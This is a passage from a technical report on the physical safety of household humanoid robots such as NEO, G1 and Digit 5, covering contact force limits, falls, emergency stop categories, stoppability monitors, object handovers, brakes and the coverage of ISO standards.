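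The wider problem is the assumption that pain comes well before injury. Park and colleagues state it, and Behrens and colleagues checked it on arms and legs before moving on to more delicate parts of the body. The assumption is reasonable for a healthy adult, but if someone has osteoporosis or thin skin, or takes blood thinners, a push that hardly hurts may crack a rib or cause heavy bruising. A person with nerve damage may not feel the push at all.

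The formula also permits higher speeds around children, because a body with a smaller effective mass moves away sooner and its tissue compresses less. If a child's chest counted as 8 kg instead of 40, the permitted speed for the 30 kg robot would rise from 0.54 to 0.77 metres a second. But the collision moves the child away by knocking her over. By conservation of momentum, a 30 kg robot walking at 1.4 metres a second would push a 12 kg toddler to about 1 metre a second, and a 70 kg adult to about 0.4. The toddler may then hit her head on the floor, and an older person may break a hip. DGUV says that a robot must not knock a worker over, but the force limits do not ensure this.

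ISO's draft report *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025) proposes contact limits for machines in general, but it has the same gaps. It focuses on adults and excludes contact above the shoulders and injuries from a later fall. It is stricter than ISO/TS 15066 in some respects, allowing 54 newtons per square centimetre for trapping where ISO/TS 15066 allows 120 on the breastbone. It also sets lower limits for contacts that can happen to the same person more than once a day, which suits a home where people and the robot pass each other constantly. ISO sent the draft back to the committee in early 2026.

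The warning about elderly people and children in the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 covers only ISO 13855, on approach speeds, and ISO 15534, on body dimensions. It does not cover pain limits. The standard walking speed of 1.6 metres a second is cautious for an older person with a stick, who walks more slowly. A child running at 3 metres a second covers 3.3 metres in a response time of 1.1 seconds, so she would need that much distance even if the robot stood still.

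Until better data exist, a manufacturer could treat the adult limits as a maximum and set its own lower ones. Halving the permitted force, for example, halves the permitted speed, to about 0.27 metres a second for the chest. That is slow but usable for a robot that folds laundry, though the factor of one half would be a guess.

### Light limbs, tendon drives and soft covers

Designers can raise the permitted speed by reducing the robot's effective mass or softening the contact. 1X does both in NEO. Its tendon drives pull the joints through cords, so the heavy motors can sit closer to the body and less mass swings with the hand. In the table above, a 2 kg forearm may touch a chest at more than twice the speed permitted for the whole robot. The benefit depends on posture, because a bent arm can fold when it hits something, while a straight arm pushing along its own length has the weight of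 the body behind it.

Making a robot lighter only slightly raises the speed at which it could touch a person. *1X unveils NEO Beta as it prepares to deploy humanoids* (Oitzman, 2024) reports that rival humanoids weigh from 35 kg for the G1 to 70 kg for Figure 02, while 1X was aiming for 25 kg. By the formula, a 70 kg robot could touch a chest at 0.41 metres a second, compared with 0.54 for NEO at its current 30 kg. The difference is small because a person who isn't trapped moves away from either robot. Weight matters more when someone is trapped or when the robot falls.

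Padding spreads the force over a larger area, which lowers the pressure, but the force limit still applies. On the breastbone, the force limit becomes stricter than the pressure limit once the contact area exceeds about 1.2 square centimetres, roughly the size of a fingernail. Above that area, padding helps only by compressing. At the 280-newton limit, the chest itself compresses by about 11 millimetres. For a 30 kg robot moving at 1.4 metres a second to stay within the limit, the chest and padding together would have to compress by about 76 millimetres. The padding would have to compress by about 65 millimetres, so it would have to be thicker than that. Padding is still worth having, but it cannot make normal walking speed acceptable under this limit.

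1X's published material on NEO's contact safety describes design features, mainly the soft body and covered joints. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, also mentions touch sensing and force control in the hands. These features should help, but we found no published measurement of the force with which NEO hits or squeezes a person. No test standard covers these forces for home robots either. ISO (2023) specifies how to measure forces and pressures in contacts between people and robots, but only for professional use. It excludes consumer robots, though it allows others to apply its methods to them where appropriate.

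*Development of Dual-Arm Human Companion Robots That Can Dance* describes an impact test of a two-armed robot intended for kindergartens. The robot's arm struck downwards at a force sensor on a desk 20 times, without any padding. The average peak force was 94.6 newtons, excluding outliers, and the paper concludes that the robot's greatest possible impact is below human pain thresholds. That conclusion holds for an adult's chest but not for the face, where DGUV's limit is 65 newtons, and a child in a kindergarten is likely to get her face in the way. A safety test should also report the hardest blow, which an average without outliers leaves out.

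### What the robot is holding

A soft robot can still injure someone with an object it is carrying. A tray, for example, has hard corners that the robot's padding does not cover. DGUV counts the object as part of the robot system, so it has to meet the same limits as the arm. An 8 kg laundry basket, NEO's full arm payload, adds to the effective mass and lowers the permitted speed for contact with a person's chest from 0.54 to 0.46 metres per second.

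Force limits offer little protection when a robot is holding a knife. If the tip has an area of 0.02 square centimetres, a push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of milk, produces 500 newtons per square centimetre. That is four times the limit for lasting contact on the breastbone, and the robot's contact sensing might not detect such a small force. According to Behrens and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 does not allow any sharp shapes on the robot's surface. A robot carrying a mug of hot tea can also scald a child without touching her.

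Speed and force limits cannot deal with the hazards of sharp or hot objects, so the manufacturer has to restrict what the robot carries and how. 1X's block on cooking removes some of the worst cases. DGUV advises turning edges away from the worker while the arm moves, which works when there is one worker in a known place. In a home, people may be on any side of the robot, so a sheath on the knife or a lid on the mug protects them better.

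## Stopping a robot that falls over without power

The limits on speed and force apply to a robot that stays upright, but a two-legged robot can also injure people by falling on them. Cutting its power, the standard way to stop a factory machine, makes it fall. Its safe state must therefore be one it reaches and holds with its power on. Engineers can already build such a stop, but they don't yet know how often it will fail.

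### Why standing still takes power

When a humanoid robot loses power, its hips, knees and ankles give way and it falls. Its legs are chains of joints that bend unless motors hold them straight, and the area under its feet is small. A table stands without power because its legs are rigid and its weight acts well inside the area between them.

A humanoid standing still corrects its balance many times a second, so it needs a charged battery, working sensors, a running computer and motors with enough strength left to react. A fixed arm needs none of these to stay in place, because its brakes hold it when the power is off.

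Ding and colleagues, the Siemens engineers behind the G1 test cell, call this difference the fail-passive gap. The established standards treat a machine without energy as safe, so they include no method for a machine that becomes dangerous without it.

Battery life also limits how long a robot can hold an active safe state. Digit 5, a factory and warehouse humanoid that Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, works for up to 90 minutes on a charge, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). A humanoid that stopped in the hall while its owner was at work would have to sit or lie down before its battery ran out.

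### How hard a falling robot lands

A rigid rod tipping over from upright gives a first estimate. Suppose the rod is 1.68 metres tall, like NEO, with its mass spread evenly and its foot fixed in place:

1. Its centre of mass starts 0.84 metres above the floor, half its height L. The fall releases an energy of m × g × L/2, which is about 250 joules for a 30 kg robot and about 580 joules for a 70 kg one.
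2. The rod turns about its foot, so when it reaches the floor all this energy is rotation, ½ × (mL²/3) × ω², where ω is the speed of rotation.
3. Setting the two energies equal gives ω = √(3g/L). The top end moves at ω × L.

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.68) ≈ 7 metres a second

The mass cancels out of the speed, so a light robot's head lands as fast as a heavy one's. The energy still grows with weight and height:

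| Robot | Weight | Height | Energy of the fall | Speed of the top end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 35 kg | 1.32 m | 230 J | 6.2 m/s |
| NEO | 30 kg | 1.68 m | 250 J | 7.0 m/s |
| A 70 kg humanoid of NEO's height | 70 kg | 1.68 m | 580 J | 7.0 m/s |
| Digit 5 | 128.8 kg | 1.80 m | 1,140 J | 7.3 m/s |

NEO's fall releases more than eight times the kinetic energy it has at walking speed, which is about 29 joules. If a toddler stood 0.8 metres in front of the rod, it would hit their head at about 2.5 metres a second. The collision formula allowed at most 0.2 metres a second for contact with a face, even by a light forearm. There is also little time to get away, because the rod takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor from a lean of 5 degrees.

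The estimate treats the robot as a rod, which overstates its reach and the energy of the impact. A real robot's joints fold, so it may drop partly straight down, and its gears and padding absorb some of the energy. Other simplifications make the estimate too low, because a heavy battery in the chest raises the centre of mass, a walking robot adds its forward motion to the fall, and an outstretched arm lands further away than the head would. The figures are still good enough to show that a fall is probably the most violent thing a slow home robot can do to someone nearby.

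Humanoid makers say they know of no one seriously hurt or killed by their robots, according to Mint's summer 2026 article *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, though few of the robots work close to people so far.

### What Siemens could and could not grade

In the Siemens cell, a G1 carries one-inch cubes between two stations on a conveyor. The workspace measures about 3 by 1.5 metres, and the conveyor encloses most of it. The cell has a light curtain across the open side and an emergency stop button. Both are connected to a safety controller, which sends the stop to the robot over a wireless link with numbered messages and a signal-loss timer. Software on the G1's own computer receives the message and makes the balancing software halt the robot and keep it standing.

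Ding and colleagues used certified components for everything outside the robot, so any part they could not grade had to be inside it. They compared the cell with a Siemens example of an ordinary emergency stop, which has three parts. The part that detects the button press fails dangerously about 0.9 times per billion hours, the safety controller about 5 times, and the pair of contactors, heavy-duty relays that cut the motor power, about 1.5 times. Together, the three parts have one dangerous failure per 136 million hours, which is more than 13 times better than PL e requires.

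These figures apply to the example, and engineers would have to recalculate the first two links for the parts in the G1's cell, which they can do with established methods. They can't do this for the third link, because the G1 has no contactors. It relies instead on the wireless connection, an ordinary computer with no safety rating and Unitree's proprietary balancing software. A contactor's maker can say how many switching cycles it lasts, and the controller can check that both contactors have opened. Nobody has published comparable data on how often the balancing software fails or how it behaves when it does. Without a figure for the third link, the whole chain has no performance level.

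The time budget is split in a similar way:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| The input module passes the signal on | 4–10 ms |
| The safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| The wireless link carries the stop | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before the timer treats the link as lost |
| The robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms |
| The robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

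About nine tenths of the worst-case 1.1 seconds passes inside the robot, in the part that nobody can grade. That total assumes a working wireless link. If the link fails, the full 192-millisecond delay brings the total to almost 1.3 seconds, and a person walking towards the robot covers another 25 centimetres in the extra time.

The team then deliberately broke the connection while the robot was moving. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected the antenna, unplugged the cable to the access point and stopped the safety controller, doing each three times. In all 12 trials, the G1 came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

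This improves on some earlier humanoids. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a version of Digit that had its safety controller outside the robot and fell if communication failed. Agility later put a safety controller on board.

Twelve trials are weak evidence of reliability, because a stop that failed one time in five would still pass all twelve about 7% of the time. The test plan also included 20 to 30 trials each of people breaking the light curtain while the robot walked, picked up a cube or put one down, but Ding and colleagues leave the reliability and stopping-distance results to a later study.

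Running time alone could hardly close the gap. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). If there had been no dangerous failures in that time, those hours would show with 95% confidence only that such failures are rarer than one per 22,000 hours, which is in the range of PL a, the lowest level. Demonstrating PL d this way would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, and any change to the balancing software could mean starting again.

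### A standing robot and the stop categories

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's halt to stop category 1. But the definitions point to category 2, because the G1's motors have to stay powered after the halt to keep it upright. The Siemens team says the power serves "to achieve and hold the stop", and category 1 does not include holding the stop with power. The team adds that a firm classification would require checking whether and when the power goes off.

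The category label matters because ISO 13850 accepts only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. *Stop Categories*, an article for machine builders, recommends category 2 for machines that need power to stay in a safe state, but notes that emergency stops may not use it. This is a conflict for a standing humanoid, which needs both power to stay in a safe state and an emergency stop.

Balanced standing can therefore serve as a protective stop if a reliable system monitors the standstill, but it does not comply with ISO 13850 as the end point of an emergency stop. To comply, the robot would have to move into a posture that is stable without power, such as sitting or lying down, and then switch its motors off. This would be a category 1 stop, which the standard allows.

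According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, Agility says Digit has a category 1 stop and an on-board safety controller that meets PL d. The safety of people nearby after such a stop depends on Digit's posture when it loses power, because it would fall if it were just standing. So far, Agility has kept its deployed Digits behind physical barriers.

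### When the stop arrives mid-step

A stop signal can arrive at any point in the robot's stride. If both feet are on the floor, the robot has a fairly large area to brake over and can halt quickly. If one foot is in the air, freezing would leave the moving body above a single small foot and the robot would tip over, so it has to finish the step and put the raised foot where it can bring the body to rest.

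The capture point is the place where a walking robot must step to come to a stop. In the simplest model, which treats the body as a single mass at a constant height h moving at speed v, the capture point lies v × √(h/g) ahead of the centre of mass. For a centre of mass 0.84 metres up and NEO's walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, this is about 41 centimetres. At 0.5 metres a second it is about 15 centimetres, roughly as far as a human-sized foot extends in front of the ankle. A robot that walks slowly may therefore be able to stop without another step, so the speed cap that softens collisions also makes falls less likely.

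A robot walking at full speed still needs clear floor ahead of it after someone triggers a stop. In a home, a toy car or the child who triggered the stop may be in the way.

Ding and colleagues point out that stopping too abruptly can make a humanoid fall by pushing it past what its balancing software can correct, although a shorter stop is safer on most machines. The separation-distance formula therefore has to use the longest stopping time at any point in the stride. Until better methods exist, they recommend limiting how abruptly the robot can stop, restricting its walking speed and treating any fault in the balancing software as a fall hazard that needs physical protection. A factory can keep people out of the robot's reach, but a home can confidently adopt only the limits on braking and speed.

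### Predicting whether a stop will still work

If some moments are bad ones for stopping, a robot could watch for them and stop earlier. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this. They first fixed what a stop means. A separate stopping program takes over and brings the robot to a standing posture with both feet on the ground and the arms in a default position. The network then learns to estimate, for any moment during a task, the probability that this program would succeed:

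1. The robot carries out its task while the team records its position, posture and motion.
2. A simulator puts a virtual copy of the robot into one of the recorded states and triggers the stop. The state counts as safe if the copy reaches the standing posture, and as unsafe if it falls or hits something on the way.
3. The network trains on these labelled states.
4. The team finds the kinds of state where the network makes its worst errors, samples more of them from new runs and trains it again.

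The fourth step matters because most moments in a task are safe, and the network learns little from them. While the robot works, the monitor can trigger a stop itself if the network's estimated chance of a safe stop falls below a threshold, without waiting for someone to press a button at a worse moment.

The team tested the method, called PRISM, on a G1 that took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and released it. The simulation tests used 400 starting points, and the tests on the physical robot used 40 recorded runs, five of which were not used to train the network.

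| Test | Training states | Safe states identified correctly | Unsafe states identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, targeted sampling | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, even sampling, similar amount of data | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, even sampling, more data | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Physical G1, targeted sampling | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Physical G1, even sampling, more data | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

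Targeted sampling worked about as well as even sampling with about 40% less data. On the physical robot, the monitor missed about one in 17 unsafe states and raised a false alarm in three out of ten safe states. Sun and colleagues consider this trade-off reasonable because a missed danger is worse than an unnecessary stop. In a home, the owner of a robot that stopped this often would probably look for a way to turn the monitor off.

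The results are also less informative about falling than the method's purpose suggests, because most unsafe labels came from states in which the robot's legs were still and its arms would have hit something while returning to the default position. The estimated risk therefore rose when the G1 was picking up or putting down the object and stayed low while it walked. The stopping program has no information about the robot's surroundings, so a shelf or a person in the way of the arms makes a stop unsafe. The labels for the physical robot also came from simulated stops, so the accuracy figures depend on how realistic the simulator is.

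The monitor also did worse on a grippier simulated floor, where the share of unsafe states it caught dropped from 88.8% to 74.7%. When the robot's feet stick instead of slipping slightly and using up some of its momentum, it can trip over its own toes. A home robot may have to cross tiles, a rug and a rubber bath mat within a few steps.

Sun and colleagues go too far when they compare the monitor with industrial safety grades. At its strictest setting, it caught 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but also rejected 38% of safe ones. The team argues that anything above 99% satisfies the requirements of SIL 2. For a safety function that works continuously, SIL 2 means at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The percentage of states classified correctly is not an hourly failure rate, and it leaves out failures of the computer, the cameras and the stopping program itself.

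The Siemens paper, which came out five months later and shares three authors with this one, is more cautious. It says such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but cannot by itself support certification. That seems to be a better interpretation of the same evidence.

The monitor is also not yet ready for home robots. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (September 2026), researchers currently use it to alert a human operator rather than as an automatic trigger. Sun expects that robots could later use it themselves to spend less time in states from which they cannot stop safely. A manufacturer of home robots would also have to train the monitor for many rooms and tasks, whereas the Siemens test covered one room and one task.

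### Wheels, sitting down, soft falls and brakes

Designers have four main ways to reduce the danger. They differ mostly in how much of the robot has to keep working during the stop.

| Option | What it needs during the stop | With the power off | Main weakness in a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled base | Brakes | The robot stays upright | It cannot use stairs, and hard braking can tip it when its arms are raised |
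| Sitting or kneeling first | Working legs, sensors and software | The robot stays down if the posture is stable | It needs clear floor and cannot begin in the middle of a step |
| Trained fall | Working motors and software | The robot lies on the floor | Its training protects the robot, not a person underneath |
| Joint brakes | Nothing | The robot stands stiffly, or topples if it was off balance | A small push knocks it over |

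A wheeled robot comes closest to the factory solution because it can cut its power and remain standing. Dexmate, an American company that makes robots with wheels and long arms, puts the battery and electronics in the base. "It will not fall," its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told Mint. It can still tip if it brakes too hard, however. A robot whose centre of mass is 0.4 metres up and 0.25 metres behind its front wheels can brake at about 6 metres per second squared before it tips. If it raises a heavy load and its centre of mass rises to 0.8 metres, that limit halves to about 3. Stopping from 1.4 metres per second in 0.4 seconds requires 3.5, which exceeds the limit, so the manufacturer has to restrict the robot's speed when its arms are up.

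Two-wheeled robots that balance like a Segway get no such benefit, since they also fall without power.

Agility's Digit 5 uses sensors to detect people nearby, and it steers away, stands still or sits down in response. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops down when a person comes round a corner. If sitting halves the height of its centre of mass, it also halves the energy of a fall, but for Digit 5 that would still leave about 570 joules, as much as a 70 kg humanoid toppling from upright. More importantly, a seated robot can have a base wide enough to keep it from falling over with its motors off.

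The crouch depends on everything that balanced standing depends on, and it is of little use if a knee motor has failed. No independent test of it exists yet. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the company was still building the safety case, and early customers will get the robot in the first half of 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Agility intends to start in industry, which its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, described as the path to the home.

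When a robot cannot avoid falling, it can still fall in a way that does it less damage. Several groups have trained humanoids to do this, and all found that switching off is the worst choice for the robot. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a G1 whose motors gave no torque had the hardest impacts, with several peaks above 400 newtons. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a limp robot with one holding a default pose, one running an ordinary trained controller and one trained to protect itself. The limp robot did worst on contact force, motion energy and joint load, and the one trained to protect itself did best on contact force and motion energy.

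The ordinary controller produced higher contact forces and joint loads than simply holding a pose, so software that keeps trying to balance when the robot can no longer prevent a fall can make the fall worse. *SafeFall* (2025) pairs a fall predictor with a protective falling program so that the robot can switch to that program in time.

Padding further reduces the impact of a controlled fall. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a humanoid with soft protective parts learned to turn so that these parts landed first, using motion-capture recordings of people falling. This reduced the impact compared with passive falling.

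All of these studies aim to protect the robot, and none measured what a fall would do to a person. The limp G1's peak forces of 400 newtons are well above the ISO/TS 15066 limit for a brief impact on the chest. A controller that turns the robot to land on its padding may also turn it towards a child. Researchers could train a robot to fall away from people, or to fall across as little floor as possible, but they would need to reward that in training and test it with dummies.

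The German company Neura Robotics describes something close to the second idea for its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1. According to Mint, founder David Reger said the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This would protect someone standing a metre away, but not a toddler holding on to the robot's leg. Reger gave no measurements.

A fallen robot can still be dangerous while its motors have power. In footage that circulated in February 2026, a G1 lost its balance during a show in China and thrashed on the ground, hitting a man in the nose. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* quotes Eren Chen, who blamed training that makes the robot do whatever it takes to get up. His explanation deserves some caution because he says he works for a competitor, Booster Robotics, but it fits other videos of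 falling G1s, and the Beijing conference robot behaved similarly. Once a humanoid is lying down, a category 0 stop is usually right, so its safety controller should cut power to the motors as soon as it detects the fall.

Joint brakes, which close by themselves when the power goes, work well on fixed arms, but on a humanoid they would lock the legs. A walking robot would topple stiffly, much like the rod in the estimate above, and one standing still would stay up until something bumped it. With the centre of mass 0.84 metres up and 10 centimetres behind the toes, less than 2 joules would tip a 30 kg robot over. A 12 kg toddler running at 3 metres a second has about 54 joules of kinetic energy. Brakes are more useful after the robot has sat down, when they can hold the posture without power.

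Wheels give the most dependable stop of the four on the evidence so far, and a buyer who lives on one floor loses little by choosing them. Claims Journal also describes legged humanoids as less predictable than wheeled machines and riskier near people. Legs are easier to justify in a house with stairs, but a fall on the stairs releases more energy than the rod estimate accounts for, and the robot has nowhere to sit down safely.

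### ISO 25785-1 and the homes it leaves out

ISO began work on a standard for these robots because no existing one covered them. According to the proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots with actively controlled stability, and ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces.

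The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to balance and could become unstable without power. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots as examples. The standard's definition avoids disputes over what counts as a humanoid, and it excludes wheeled robots that have arms but stay upright without power.

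In early 2026, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said that ISO had approved the project in May 2025 with 36 months to finish it, according to ZDNet Korea. Publication should therefore come around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. ISO's catalogue lists the text at stage 30.20, when the committee comments on a draft, and the member countries have yet to vote. Europe began the process of adopting the standard in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

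The standard will not apply to homes. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and ISO lists consumer and household robots as examples of what falls outside its scope. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by a human operator. For robots in non-industrial settings, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, and Franklin said the working group was defining the scope carefully to avoid overlapping with that standard.

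ISO 13482 therefore covers home humanoids, although its best-known worked example is a wheeled robot. The 2024 draft has a clause on stability control, but each manufacturer must still decide for itself which final posture is safe beside a child, how reliable the balancing software must be, and how much energy a fall may release when people are within reach.

An industrial standard can solve part of this problem by keeping workers at least a robot's height away. ISO plans a separate second part on how companies integrate the robots into their workplaces, which is when a factory adds barriers and marks out walkways. Homes don't go through this step. If 1X delivers its first NEOs by the end of 2026 and ISO keeps to its schedule, legged robots will be in homes for well over a year before even the industrial rules exist.

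DIN's *Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2026) lists ISO 18646-5, a standard for legged service robots that appeared in July 2026. It specifies performance tests of how these robots move around, so a good result would show that a robot walks well, but not what it does when somebody presses the stop button.

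## What happens to loads, people and rooms after the robot stops

A robot that halts without falling over can still hurt someone. Its hand may be holding a hot pan or a child's wrist, its body may be in somebody's way, and a burner it lit may still be on. Engineers can plan for these hazards in a factory cell because the arm does one job and they know what it is holding at each moment. A home robot could be doing any of several dozen jobs when it stops.

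In a 2016 presentation, the Japan Embedded Systems Technology Association described conventional robot safety as keeping people away and shutting off energy. It argued that robots that operate among people also need a kind of safety that does not depend on stopping.

### Six stops and four responses

The table compares four responses in six household situations. Cutting power turns the motors off at once, and holding still keeps them on. Releasing means opening the hand or taking away support. Finishing or retreating means making one more slow movement to end the danger. The entries are engineering judgements, not test results.

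| When the stop arrives | Cut power | Hold still | Release | Finish or retreat | Safest response, and what the robot needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is holding a pan of boiling water | The arm may sag and tip the pan | The pan stays level while the battery lasts | The pan falls | The robot puts the pan down | Hold still, then put the pan down when nobody is near. It needs to know that the load is hot, where people are and which surface is clear |
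| Its hand is closed on a child's wrist | A slack hand lets go, a locked one does not | The grip continues | The child is free | Backing away drags the child | Stop the arm and open the hand. It needs to know that it is gripping a person, and that the child will not fall if it lets go |
| It is halfway up a staircase | It falls down the stairs | It balances on a narrow tread | It drops its load or loses the handrail | It reaches a landing | Finish the step, pause, then go to the nearest landing. It needs to know where its feet and any people are, and how much charge is left |
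| It is supporting an older person who is standing up | The person falls unless the mechanism locks | The person has support but is stuck half-standing | The person falls | The robot lowers the person onto the chair | Hold still, then lower the person slowly. It needs to know how much weight it is carrying and whether the chair is still there |
| It is blocking the only door during a fire | It becomes an obstacle that is hard to shift | It blocks the exit | Whatever it drops adds to the obstacle | It clears the doorway | Retreat slowly. It needs to know that it is in a doorway, that there is a fire and which way people are going |
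| It has just lit a hob | The burner stays on | The burner stays on | The burner stays on | The robot turns the burner off | Turn the burner off, then move away. It needs to know that it lit the burner and that its arm still works |

Cutting power, the usual response in factories, is not the best choice in any of the six cases. Letting go of the child's wrist is right, but letting go of the pan or the older person would injure someone.

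In most of these cases, the robot can start by stopping its travel and continuing to support its load. The exceptions are when it is gripping a wrist, where it has to open its fingers immediately, and when it is on a staircase, where it has to finish its step. What it does a few seconds later depends on the situation. A manufacturer could therefore build one dependable first response and devote more time, sensing and computation to choosing the next action.

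When a robot carrying a pan of water brakes, the water's surface tilts at an angle whose tangent is the deceleration divided by gravitational acceleration. Stopping from 0.5 metres a second in 0.4 seconds raises the water by about 1.5 centimetres at the rim of a 24-centimetre pan. Stopping in the same time from NEO's walking speed of 1.4 metres a second raises it by about 4.3 centimetres, and sudden braking can make the wave up to twice as high. Because a robot may have to stop at any moment, it has to move slowly whenever it carries hot liquid.

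A fall on stairs is more dangerous because of the added height. NEO's fall on level ground releases about 250 joules. Halfway up a 2.7-metre flight, a 30 kg robot has about 400 joules more to lose than it would on level ground.

### Holding on and letting go

The designer of a robot hand has to decide what the fingers do when the power fails. Fingers that lock will keep hold of a pan but also of a child, while fingers that go slack will release both. The European Union's Machinery Regulation favours locking, because a power failure must not cause a piece held by the machine to "fall or be ejected". A manufacturer that follows this rule with locking fingers needs another way to free a person.

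While the power is on, the robot can choose whether to let go of an object, but it has to work out whether somebody has really taken it. Handovers between two people take about half a second on average, according to *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023). A review, *Object Handovers* (2020), reports that the giver grips harder than necessary and adjusts that grip roughly in proportion to the share of the weight still in their hand. In *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023), most participants took longer to let go of heavier objects, and the paper recommends that robots do the same.

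Many robots use a much simpler rule. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025), the robot opened its gripper when a person pulled with 3 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 grams. If nobody pulled that hard, it let go anyway 10 seconds after asking the person to take the object. This rule is reasonable in a laboratory with an adult who expects the object. In a kitchen, though, a toddler can pull a pan handle with 3 newtons, and the robot would drop a pan nobody had taken once the 10 seconds were up.

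Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, developed a more careful test. Their robot does not wait for a pull, but checks the person's grip itself:

1. The gripper moves the object slightly up and down.
2. A sensor in the wrist measures how hard the person resists each movement.
3. Software fits one straight line to the resistance against upward movement and another to the resistance against downward movement. It uses the latest 200 measurements and updates the lines 200 times a second.
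4. The gripper opens only if the software is 99% confident that the person can carry at least half the object's weight and can push back with half a newton in both directions.

A firm grasp resists both upward and downward movement of the object, while a hand that brushes it from below resists only downward movement. In tests with 12 people and 30 rigid objects, the robot succeeded in 97.5% of handovers. That was over 30% better than two common methods, one that lets go when the load on the gripper drops and one that reacts to any large enough change in force.

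The method works only for rigid objects, which excludes most laundry, and a strong sideways push can make it give the wrong result. It would probably also make the robot release a child's wrist, since a wrist resists in both directions. But so does an older person leaning on the robot's hand, and letting go of them would be dangerous. The robot can't tell from force alone whether a person wants to be released or needs support.

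### Brakes, gravity and a flat battery

What a raised arm does without power depends on its joints.

| Type of joint | When the power goes | When someone pushes the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Brake that a spring closes | The arm drops a little, then locks | It stays put until someone releases the brake |
| Screw or gear that only the motor can turn | The arm stays where it is | It stays put |
| Easily turned drive that uses its own motor as a brake | The arm sinks slowly | It moves with some resistance |
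| Easily turned drive with no braking | The arm falls | It moves freely |

A spring brake takes a moment to close. If a straight, horizontal arm falls freely for a tenth of a second, its hand drops about 7 centimetres, enough to tip a full pan. In a category 1 stop, the controller can close the brakes before it turns the motors off, which avoids the drop. After a sudden loss of power, it can do this only if the robot stores a little energy for the purpose.

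An arm that sinks slowly is gentler, but it may lower a kettle to within a toddler's reach. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to prevent a stopped part from drifting out of position or to make sure that the drift is harmless.

A flat battery should be the easiest failure to handle, because the robot can predict it. The robot needs enough reserve energy to end whatever it is doing, and it should not start on a staircase or begin lifting without that reserve. The energy needed is often small. Raising an 80 kg adult by 0.9 metres takes about 700 joules, or 0.2 watt-hours, while a phone battery stores around 15 watt-hours. A small backup battery could therefore finish a lift or put down a pan, provided that it could deliver enough current. Keeping a humanoid balanced for an afternoon would take much more energy.

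Under the EU regulation, neither the loss nor the return of power may lead to a dangerous situation. In particular, the machine must not start unexpectedly, and a power failure must not prevent a stop that someone has already ordered. ISO's 2024 draft for service robots has its own clause on power failure. Japan's standard for mobile robots with arms, JIS B 8446-4, covers only robots that stay upright with the power off, such as those on wheels or tracks. It therefore leaves out the hardest case, robots that fall over when they lose power, and does not apply to two-legged home robots.

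### Freeing a trapped person and moving a dead robot

To allow for rescue, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires that people can move a factory robot's joints without motor power in an emergency, and that one person can do it alone if practicable. A trained worker knows where the brake release is and supports the arm before pressing it, because the arm may fall once the brake opens.

At home, the rescuer may be an elderly person who has never read the manual, so the robot's fingers and arm need separate releases. Opening the fingers doesn't make any heavy part fall, so a plainly marked lever on the back of the hand could be available to everyone. It should work without power, a phone or a code. Releasing the arm's brakes is more dangerous because the arm can drop. A manufacturer could put those releases under a cover and add a damper so that the arm sinks slowly.

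A child could pull the finger lever while the robot is holding a pan. This risk is a reason to keep the robot from carrying boiling water near children, but it doesn't justify leaving out the lever.

The EU regulation's rule on trapped people covers those enclosed inside a machine. Manufacturers must prevent this or, if they can't, provide a means of calling for help. A robot hand around a wrist does not fit that wording well, though the general rules on moving parts still apply.

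If a robot stops in a doorway, a frightened person may need to push it aside. Dragging a 30 kg robot, about the weight of NEO, across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 takes about 150 newtons. Bolli and Asada, in *Elderly Bodily Assistance Robot (E-BAR)*, used 120 newtons as the greatest sideways force their design had to withstand from an older user. Someone who could push no harder than that could not move the 30 kg robot. The 150 kg robot in ISO's guidance would take over 700 newtons to move with its wheels locked, but perhaps 30 to 50 if they could roll. A wheel release that anyone can reach would therefore help more than making the robot lighter.

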